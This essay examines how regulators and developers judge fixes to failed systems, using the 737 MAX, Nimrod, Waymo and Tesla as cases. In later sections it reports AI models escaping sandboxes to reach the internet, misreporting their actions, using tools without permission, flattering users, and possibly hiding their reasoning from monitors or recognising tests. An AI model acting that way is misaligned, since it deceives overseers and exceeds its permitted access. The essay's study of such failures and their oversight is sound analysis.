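Somebody has to judge whether an old record applies to a new system, whether a diagnosis fits the facts and whether a test is realistic. If only the developers make these judgements, nobody checks the assumptions they share. An outside examiner has less reason to defend the first diagnosis and may consider a cause the developers ruled out too early.

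The examiner also needs the raw results, including a log of any failed attempts before a clean run. Good advice is of limited use if the developers can ignore it. The consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent position sensor for the Therac-25 three months before the next overdose, but had no power to keep the machines out of use until AECL fitted one.

Independence is a matter of degree. An examiner might have no financial tie to a company but see only the documents the company chooses to hand over. A government agency might have full access and the power to refuse approval, but if it approved the original design, it has its own mistake to defend. It therefore helps to ask who chose and paid the examiners, what they could see and test for themselves, whether they can publish unwelcome findings, and what happens if they reject the system.

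### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, reports in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS.

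On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Repairers had miscalibrated one of the sensors, and its false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down. Each time the pilots countered this with their electric switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released them.

The FAA made a quick risk assessment on 5 November and decided that it had to act urgently. Two days later, it issued an emergency directive in which it told pilots to use a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves without their command. This was an interim measure while Boeing worked on the software, and the aircraft stayed in service.

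In December the FAA made a fuller estimate, which a US House committee released a year later. Without a correction to MCAS, the FAA expected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 in 100 crews responded correctly when MCAS malfunctioned. That total covered decades of flying by a fleet expected to reach about 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were in service that winter, so the estimate implied only about a 1% chance that one of them would crash in the four months after the directive.

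On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. An event with a 1% chance sometimes happens, but a second crash so soon after the first made it more likely that the estimate was far too low.

The figure for crews was probably the weakest part of Boeing's safety analysis. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to the House committee's investigation. An examiner with access to Boeing's raw results would have had good reason to doubt that ordinary crews could cope.

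The Ethiopian pilots tried to follow the procedure. Ethiopia's preliminary report says they switched off the electric power to the stabiliser but couldn't move it by hand. Flight data suggest they then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The directive was based on a correct diagnosis, but it left the fault in place and relied on pilots to contain it quickly while several alarms were going off. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after most other regulators had already done so.

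### The evidence for letting the MAX fly again

The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares the two sensors and stops using them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can now push the nose down only once for each high reading, and it must stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

Boeing had at first concentrated on when MCAS should switch on and reset. The FAA then looked more broadly at the system that moves the stabiliser, and the new analysis revealed problems beyond MCAS. In one extremely unlikely failure, a flight computer could move the stabiliser by mistake, and safety again depended on the pilots reacting in time. Boeing added a monitor to detect and stop such commands. It also separated some wires that ran too close together to meet FAA rules. A team that had only replayed the two accidents could have missed both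 problems.

The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests and conducted about 50 hours of tests itself. Boeing and the FAA also watched two-person crews deal with failures in a simulator. Some were Boeing pilots, and others came from American and foreign airlines and were meant to represent the people who would fly the aircraft. In September 2020, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union finished their own trials of the procedures and training at London's Gatwick Airport.

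These trials tested the assumption about pilots that had failed after the first crash. The redesign also made the aircraft less dependent on that assumption, because the FAA required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly pilots carried out a procedure.

The FAA had delegated much of the original certification to Boeing. This time it made all the decisions itself about whether the MCAS changes met its rules, and its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. But the FAA had approved the faulty design, so it also appointed a Technical Advisory Board of experts who had not been involved in the original certification. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists members from NASA, the US Air Force, a government transport research centre and the FAA itself. The board began reviewing Boeing's changes in spring 2019 and delivered its final report on 17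 November 2020. The FAA lifted the grounding the next day, after addressing the board's recommendations for the return to service.

Each aircraft also had to pass a sensor test and make a readiness flight before it returned to service, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. These checks helped show that the airlines' aircraft matched the version the FAA had approved.

All this was strong evidence that one false sensor reading could no longer make MCAS force the aircraft into a dive. The evidence came from the design change and the tests with false readings, and the number of test hours added little. Even if all 4,000 hours had been ordinary flying without a failure, they would give 99% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 870 hours, far short of the one-in-a-billion target.

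### What remained in dispute

Several regulators reviewed the changes, but the FAA says they all used the same data from Boeing. Different experts can catch different mistakes in an argument, but an error in the data could mislead them all, so their agreement was weaker evidence than if each had run its own tests.

Regulators did not agree on everything. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out an extended design review, summarised in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). The agency let pilots silence a stall warning set off by a faulty sensor, and barred airlines from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to develop a further source of angle-of-attack information. EASA thought the MAX safe enough to fly without it, but critics could reasonably ask why an aircraft that had crashed twice because of bad sensor readings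 should return with only two angle-of-attack sensors.

Another criticism concerned the first approval. According to *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document published by the US Senate's commerce committee, six of the seven safety issues that the FAA identified were breaches of rules that already applied to the original design. If that is right, the FAA approved an aircraft that broke the agency's rules, and changing the aircraft could not correct how the agency made that decision.

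The FAA said its conclusions did not cover airline maintenance practices or the effectiveness of pilot training. Some critics also wanted a closer look at Boeing's factories. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory workers and criticised the FAA's supervision of the company. The blowout was unrelated to MCAS, which has not been linked to another crash since the MAX returned to service. As with NASA after Challenger, the repair itself seems to have held, but the organisation that made it still had weaknesses.

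### Building a safety case for a repaired system

A review like this produces a lot of evidence, but somebody still has to explain why it is enough. Standards often omit that explanation. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, cites the guidelines for airliner software, which set 71 objectives for the most critical programs without explaining why meeting them makes a program safe enough. He also notes that investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements but none to faulty software. MCAS was a later example of faulty requirements, because the software did what Boeing had specified.

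A safety case states a claim about a system and supports it with evidence and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. The argument usually divides the main claim into smaller ones. For example, engineers might argue separately that an aircraft part is safe on the ground, in the air, and during the transitions between them. These smaller claims establish the main one only if there are no other situations to consider, so the case has to state and defend that assumption.

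These arguments aren't proof, so the people who make them also look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A defeater can contradict the claim itself, as another accident would. It can also cast doubt on the evidence, as a gap in a test log would, or on the step from evidence to claim, as when all the tests took place on sunny days.

No evidence could show that the delivery company's robots will never again roll in front of a car, so the company needs a narrower claim, such as that the patched robot will fail on fewer than one in 5,000 demands in this town. The table sketches a case for the narrower claim, using the five claims in the company's original announcement.

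| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun caused the failure | The old robot fails when engineers add glare and stops when they remove it | The old robot also fails without glare while it is uploading video |
| The patch removes this cause | The patched robot stops at every strength of glare that defeated the old one | Engineers tested direct sun but not reflections from a wet road |
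| The patch covers similar failures | The robot passes held-out variants written by another firm | The developers had seen some of the variants |
| The patch creates no comparable danger | The robot handles 23,000 simulated demands without failing | The simulator counts a robot that halts in the road as a success |
| The tested version is the one in use | Software versions and camera models match on every robot | A repair shop has since fitted cheaper cameras |

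The company can answer a defeater with more evidence, for instance by repeating the glare tests while the robot uploads video. It can also narrow the claim to dry roads and keep the robots indoors when the roads are wet. Otherwise, it should record the defeater as a remaining doubt. A 5% doubt about each of the five smaller claims could add up to a 25% chance that at least one is false.

#### Evidence that a change makes out of date

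If the old system also had a safety case, its failure showed that some part of that case was wrong. Whoever writes the new case should find that part before adding anything, because the same false assumption may also support other claims. For the MAX, the false assumption was that pilots would react correctly in time. The same assumption applied to the flight computer failure that the later review found, although that failure had played no part in either crash.

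They then have to decide which of the old evidence still applies. A patch to the robot's vision probably doesn't affect tests of its battery, but all the earlier tests of stopping at crossings are out of date. If the company later installs a new route planner, the diagnosis of the original accident still stands, because it concerns a past event. But the record of which software is on the robots is immediately out of date, and so is the run of 23,000 demands, since the robots may now use different crossings and the planner may have introduced new faults.

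At one simulated demand a minute, repeating that run takes 16 days on a single simulator. A company with one simulator that updates its robots every two weeks would never have a complete safety case for the current version. It would have to test faster, release less often or show why most updates can't affect how the robots stop. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe modular safety cases, which divide the argument into parts so that a change doesn't require rewriting all of it, but they say it is unclear whether modular cases will be widely adopted.

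### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft's recent safety case should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case could have prevented the loss.

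The people preparing the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the task as paperwork. BAE Systems, the company that did most of the work, left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry had hired another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser, but QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

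Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, has argued more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion and overlook evidence against it. This is a particular risk for a system that has been fixed, because its makers have usually announced that it is safe before anyone writes the safety case.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", and he thought they should be short, easy to understand and written by people who work with the system. Rushby replies to supporters of traditional standards that those standards also contain an argument, but leave it unstated. A checklist can become paperwork too, and an unstated argument is harder to criticise.

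Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, accept that there is little evidence about whether safety cases make systems safer. Reports of successful projects are mostly detailed anecdotes, and the main study of safety cases' effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews. Writing a safety case also takes money and effort that could go into other safety work. But most safety activities lack such evidence too, so Habli and colleagues think researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives.

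Because there is so little evidence about safety cases in general, it makes sense to judge each one by how its authors and reviewers treated objections. A reviewer should be able to name the defeaters they raised and what the developers changed as a result. If a long document records no serious objections, probably nobody looked for them. The Nimrod case also shows that an independent adviser provides no protection without reading the documents.

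### What the law requires of a fix

US rules for medical devices require manufacturers to check their own fixes. Since 2 February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard. Under it, a manufacturer taking corrective action must determine the cause of the problem, verify that the action does not make the device less safe or effective, and review whether the action worked. These duties closely match three of the five claims in a typical assurance: the diagnosis, the removal of the cause and the absence of new harm. The duties are binding, but the manufacturer does most of the checking, and inspectors may look at the records only later. Some changes also need clearance before sale, often on the basis of substantial equivalence.

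American carmakers have to report safety defects to NHTSA and fix them free of charge, but they generally don't need its approval before releasing a fix. Waymo could therefore install its school bus update before filing a recall. NHTSA can later open a recall query to investigate whether the fix was adequate.

Tesla's Autopilot helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse, and sent them a software update with more warnings and controls. In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query to examine whether the update was adequate, because of crashes involving updated cars and the results of its own early tests. NHTSA also noted that part of the remedy worked only if owners turned it on, and that drivers could easily turn it off again.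 It could not tell from the crashes alone whether the update had reduced misuse, because that required comparing how often drivers misused Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by the end of November 2026.

NHTSA can close an investigation without deciding that the fix worked, so a company that cites a closed investigation as proof of safety is claiming more than the regulator did. In April 2026 the agency closed another inquiry, into a feature that lets Tesla owners move their parked cars by phone. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that NHTSA cited Tesla's software fixes and the small number of minor incidents, but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

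### Duties and promises in frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models also have some binding duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Neither law requires a regulator to approve repairs before a developer resumes training, whereas the FAA had to approve Boeing's changes before the MAX could fly again. Illinois also has an audit law. An audit can show whether a developer followed its own procedures, but showing that those procedures work still requires technical evidence.

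OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, is a guide to how the company's practices fit the California and EU rules. When it published the guide, OpenAI (2026) said that its main safety policy also contained practices beyond what the law requires. The framework mainly covers models the company has released. It covers models used inside the company only when there is a risk of them getting around oversight. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a framework that mainly covers released models would have left much of the danger to the company's voluntary practices.

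A company can change those practices itself. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new rules may be better, but the company decides what they require. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI also wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

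#### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, three days after reporting that an agent in training had reached the internet, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and says new abilities make AI models hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

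The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines. Under these, developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat, track whether models recognise tests, and have models attack their own sandboxes to find gaps. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and use monitoring that automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm. These safeguards are sensible responses to the summer's incidents, but a safety case would also have to explain why they are enough for a particular model and what might still go wrong.

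The guidelines also cover only training. Safety cases usually concern whether a system is safe to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A case for training a model in a sealed environment would provide little evidence about whether the model is safe to use, because the case could rely on that environment to contain bad behaviour.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts they would be enough for very advanced models. He notes that they ask for written dissents, which could serve the same purpose as defeaters. They also require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, but all three work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff to the list.

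#### The model OpenAI did not release

At the same time, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its leading model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview Mowshowitz quotes, that the new model was worse at reporting its actions honestly and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. She said it also sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

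The decision shows that OpenAI's internal tests could stop a release, which is better evidence that the company takes the tests seriously than a record of every model passing would be. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further, so anyone judging the next version should ask how it, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra did on the same tests of honesty and staying within instructions.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but OpenAI does not say either body must do so every time.

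#### Outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including code, training data and versions of models saved during training, but how much they see depends on what each assessment needs. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the government and AI companies.

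Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 4,000 hours, compared with the FAA's 60,000 on the MAX. They will examine four claims about whether a model might subvert its developers' intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

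This could form the basis of a safety case, but the claims depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, a lack of known attempts would be much weaker evidence that it had made none. The second claim could similarly fail if the model recognises the tests. Apollo can help most by looking for such problems, as reviewers of the MAX did when they looked beyond MCAS.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms give outsiders a much better view than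 a company's own summary would, but OpenAI still decides whether to train or release a model.

Evidence from staff also depends on whether they feel free to speak. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then published a letter asking it to protect open discussion of safety and the ability to monitor advanced models. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. But if other employees believe criticism is risky, they may keep quiet about problems that Apollo needs to hear about.

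## Limited release and monitoring

Reviewers can work through every objection to a fix and still have doubts that no test or document settles, such as whether a simulator leaves out a situation that occurs on real streets. Real use includes situations that nobody thought to test, so a developer can then release the new version to a few users, watch it closely and withdraw it if it fails.

A limited release also provides many more trials than most tests do. School Transportation News reports that in early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Afterwards, the district's head of transportation said, the company had "another two or three violations". A short test would probably have missed a failure this rare. If the cars had approached a bus 100 times that day, and failed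 on average once in 1,000 approaches, they would have had a 90% chance of making no mistakes.

A limited release is an experiment on the people it reaches. That matters little if the worst outcome is a late parcel. If a failure can kill, releasing fewer machines reduces the expected number of deaths but doesn't make them reversible. A terminally ill patient can agree to an operation by an unproven robot and may benefit from it, but a child getting off a school bus hasn't agreed to take part in a self-driving car's trial. Withdrawing a system doesn't undo the harm it has already done, and a company can't withdraw an AI model that it has published for anyone to download.

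Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by limiting the release to conditions in which the failure can't hurt anyone. In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo could still have carried passengers for most of the day. According to Community Impact, Waymo disagreed with the district about the risk and refused.

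### What the Austin counts show

The cameras on Austin's buses recorded what happened before and after Waymo's software update. The district's letter lists 19 violations since the school year began on 19 August, five of them after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. That makes 14 in the first 78 days, about 1.26 a week. At that rate, one would expect about 2.7 in the 15 days from 5 to 20 November.

If violations happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance of five or more when 2.7 are expected is about 14%. The old rate is an estimate from only 14 violations, and allowing for that raises the chance to about 18%. So the counts show no improvement, but they don't prove that the cars got worse. They are also poor evidence about the finished update, because all five violations happened while Waymo was still installing it.

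The result depends on when the count ends. FOX 7 Austin dates the last of the five violations to 14 November. Over the nine days to that date, one would expect 1.6 violations, and the chance of five or more would be about 2.5%. Ending the count at a violation exaggerates the rate, so this is weaker evidence of a worsening than it looks. However, the district had learned of three of the violations only in the two days before it wrote, so there may have been later ones it had not yet heard of.

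A period without violations would have been more informative. At the old rate, the chance of seeing none falls to 5% after about 2.4 weeks, so going that long without one would give good reason to think something had changed. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth or less would take ten times as long, about 24 weeks without a violation.

The weeks without violations have to be school weeks, because cars can't pass stopped school buses when none are running. If Waymo doubled its Austin fleet and the cars met twice as many buses, 12 weeks without a violation would be as informative as 24 with the original fleet. If Waymo had kept its cars off the streets during school hours, a period without violations would have shown almost nothing about the software. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that its cars handle thousands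 of encounters a week, but that figure covers the whole country.

The later counts are more favourable to the update. Austin's school district recorded its 20th violation on 1 December, and Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* describes videos of others on 11, 12 and 19 December. By 9 March, the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That makes six violations in the 16 weeks after Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November, compared with 19 in the 13 weeks before.

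If three of those 16 weeks were holidays, the earlier rate would have produced about 19 more violations in the remaining 13. If nothing had changed, the chance of six or fewer would be below 1%, even allowing for uncertainty about the earlier rate. The update therefore probably helped. The best estimate is a reduction of about 70%, although the counts are consistent with anything from about 20% to 90%. These figures support Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but violations had not stopped.

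NHTSA's figures seem to contradict this. Reuters reported that the agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after the update was complete. Most of Austin's happened before. But NHTSA's inquiry isn't limited to Austin, and it announced this finding nearly a year after the update. A longer period can contain more incidents even if the rate has fallen. Outsiders can't work out the rate because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

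Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If that is true and the period covers about 20 school weeks, it would support at least an eightfold reduction from the old Austin rate. But Waymo started counting after the last citation, which makes the record look better than if it had counted from the update. It may also have changed the software again since November, in which case the months without citations are evidence about a later version.

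### Expanding a release in stages

If a small release goes well, the developer has to decide how much to expand it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to calculate this. The assessor first states a probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. The method combines this with the amount of accident-free operation so far to calculate how much more operation the system can be expected to complete safely with, say, 95% confidence. If the system completes part of that further operation safely, the assessor repeats the calculation with the longer record.

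Suppose the assessor starts out 92% sure that the system has no such fault. After any period without an accident, the method allows further operation for about five times as long. For the other 8%, it assumes the worst possible accident rate. This is an intermediate rate, because a system with a very high rate would probably have had an accident already, and one with a very low rate would probably keep running safely. At the worst rate, the system has about a 69% chance of surviving the first period but only a 16% chance of surviving the longer one that follows. Even under this assumption, the overall risk of an accident in the longer period is just under 5%.

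The table shows how the starting confidence affects the result when the assessor wants a 95% chance of no accident.

| Starting confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation allowed, compared with past operation | Further time allowed if the fleet grows steadily, compared with time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times | 0.1 times |
| 82% | 1 time | 0.4 times |
| 92% | 5 times | 1.45 times |
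| 95% | 100 times | 9 times |

A growing fleet uses up its allowed operating time faster. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, which allows 600 vehicle-months of further operation. That would last the five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if the company added ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year would extend this to about 15 months, giving the company more time to gather evidence before it reaches the limit.

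The method can also guide a very cautious start. With a starting confidence of 80% and a required confidence of 90%, one car that runs for a month without an accident justifies running three cars the next month and nine the month after. If all goes well, the nine cars can run for another 4.3 months.

Starting confidence is hard to establish for a repaired system. Its developers missed a dangerous fault in the old version, so the evidence that no others remain has to come from the investigation, the tests and the design. Bishop and colleagues think substantial confidence that a system has no dangerous faults is plausible for simple systems in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, they suggest using confidence in a very low accident rate instead, and only for a short early period.

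The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. An update breaks that assumption unless the developers can show it doesn't make the system less safe. A single accident cancels all the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues defend this result for the early stages, when an accident would be a strong sign that the system is much more dangerous than intended.

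In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, objects that this kind of argument exposes other road users to undue risk. He says the same of the phased releases that companies often use to justify updates, and proposes expanding operation based on the safety case instead of accident-free testing. The calculation makes the risk explicit, which is better than expanding because the first month felt safe. But it doesn't make a 10% chance of a fatal accident acceptable to the people exposed to it, so Koopman's objection is strongest when the starting confidence is weak and the possible accident is serious.

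### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A limited release can also measure the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was too eager to please, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company's usual tests generally gave good results. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

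The users' approval was weak evidence because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also trained the new version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it looked at the same kind of ratings when it compared the versions. A larger trial would have measured the model's popularity more precisely but would not have shown why users liked it. Someone who checked a sample of the replies for flattery might have found the problem without a larger trial.

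By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring the full release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was quick, but it couldn't undo anything users had done on the model's advice.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests are regression tests for this failure. Listening to uneasy testers could help with problems that nobody has measured yet, but only if managers will delay a release because of an impression that may be wrong.

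To show that these changes reduced sycophancy, OpenAI would need to compare how often it occurred in real conversations before and after the changes, using the same measure. Good test results alone would not be enough, because the April version also had good results. OpenAI's later measurements of a different problem, calculator hacking, show that known misbehaviour could still get worse in a new release.

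### What to decide before the release

Before a release, developers need to decide which failures they will count, who will count them, how many will trigger a withdrawal, and how they will stop the system. If they wait until failures occur to decide, they can easily find a reason to continue.

The monitored failure should be common enough to show up in a small release and, if possible, a warning of harm rather than the harm itself. Bishop and colleagues note that assessors can count events that could have led to an accident, although sometimes only serious accidents are reliably recorded. Illegal passes of school buses are a good choice because they are dangerous but usually injure nobody. The definition of the failure also has to cover unclear cases in advance, such as a car that drives on because a remote worker gave it the wrong answer.

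Someone other than the developer should count violations. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo violations to the district, which found them only when it checked its camera footage after the incident in Georgia, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains that the cameras automatically send suspected violations to a contractor and the district's police issue the tickets. Waymo had paid every ticket on time, a police official told The Texas Tribune, but company officials at first rejected the district's assessment when it raised the matter in November.

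The developer still has to keep good records, because an outsider may see only that a car went past a bus. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that store the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data behind each decision. With these logs, investigators could tell whether a violation came from an old version, the original fault or a new fault, and how many buses the cars had passed correctly.

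The number of failures that triggers withdrawal should depend on what the developer has claimed. Suppose Waymo had claimed a tenfold reduction in violations and agreed to keep its cars off the streets at school hours if there were two within four weeks of 17 November. If the update had changed nothing, about five violations would have been expected, and the chance of at least two would have been 96%. If the claim had been true, that chance would have been about 9%. Waiting for a third violation would have cut the chance of withdrawal despite a true claim to 1.5%, but left a 12% chance that an ineffective update would not be withdrawn. Under the two-violation rule, the violation on 11 December would have triggered withdrawal. One failure should be enough if it is likely to kill someone, and a release shouldn't go ahead if only such a failure would reveal the problem.

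Finally, developers need a working way to stop the system, and stopping it has to leave people safer. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o because that version was acceptable, but when the new version is a fix, restoring the old one brings back the fault. For Waymo, a safe stop would have meant parking the cars during school hours rather than reinstalling the software from October. Developers should rehearse the stop before release, checking who can order it at seven in the morning and how long it takes to get every car off the road. They should also test the alarm, since OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for eleven days in July 2026 before a security alert led to an investigation.
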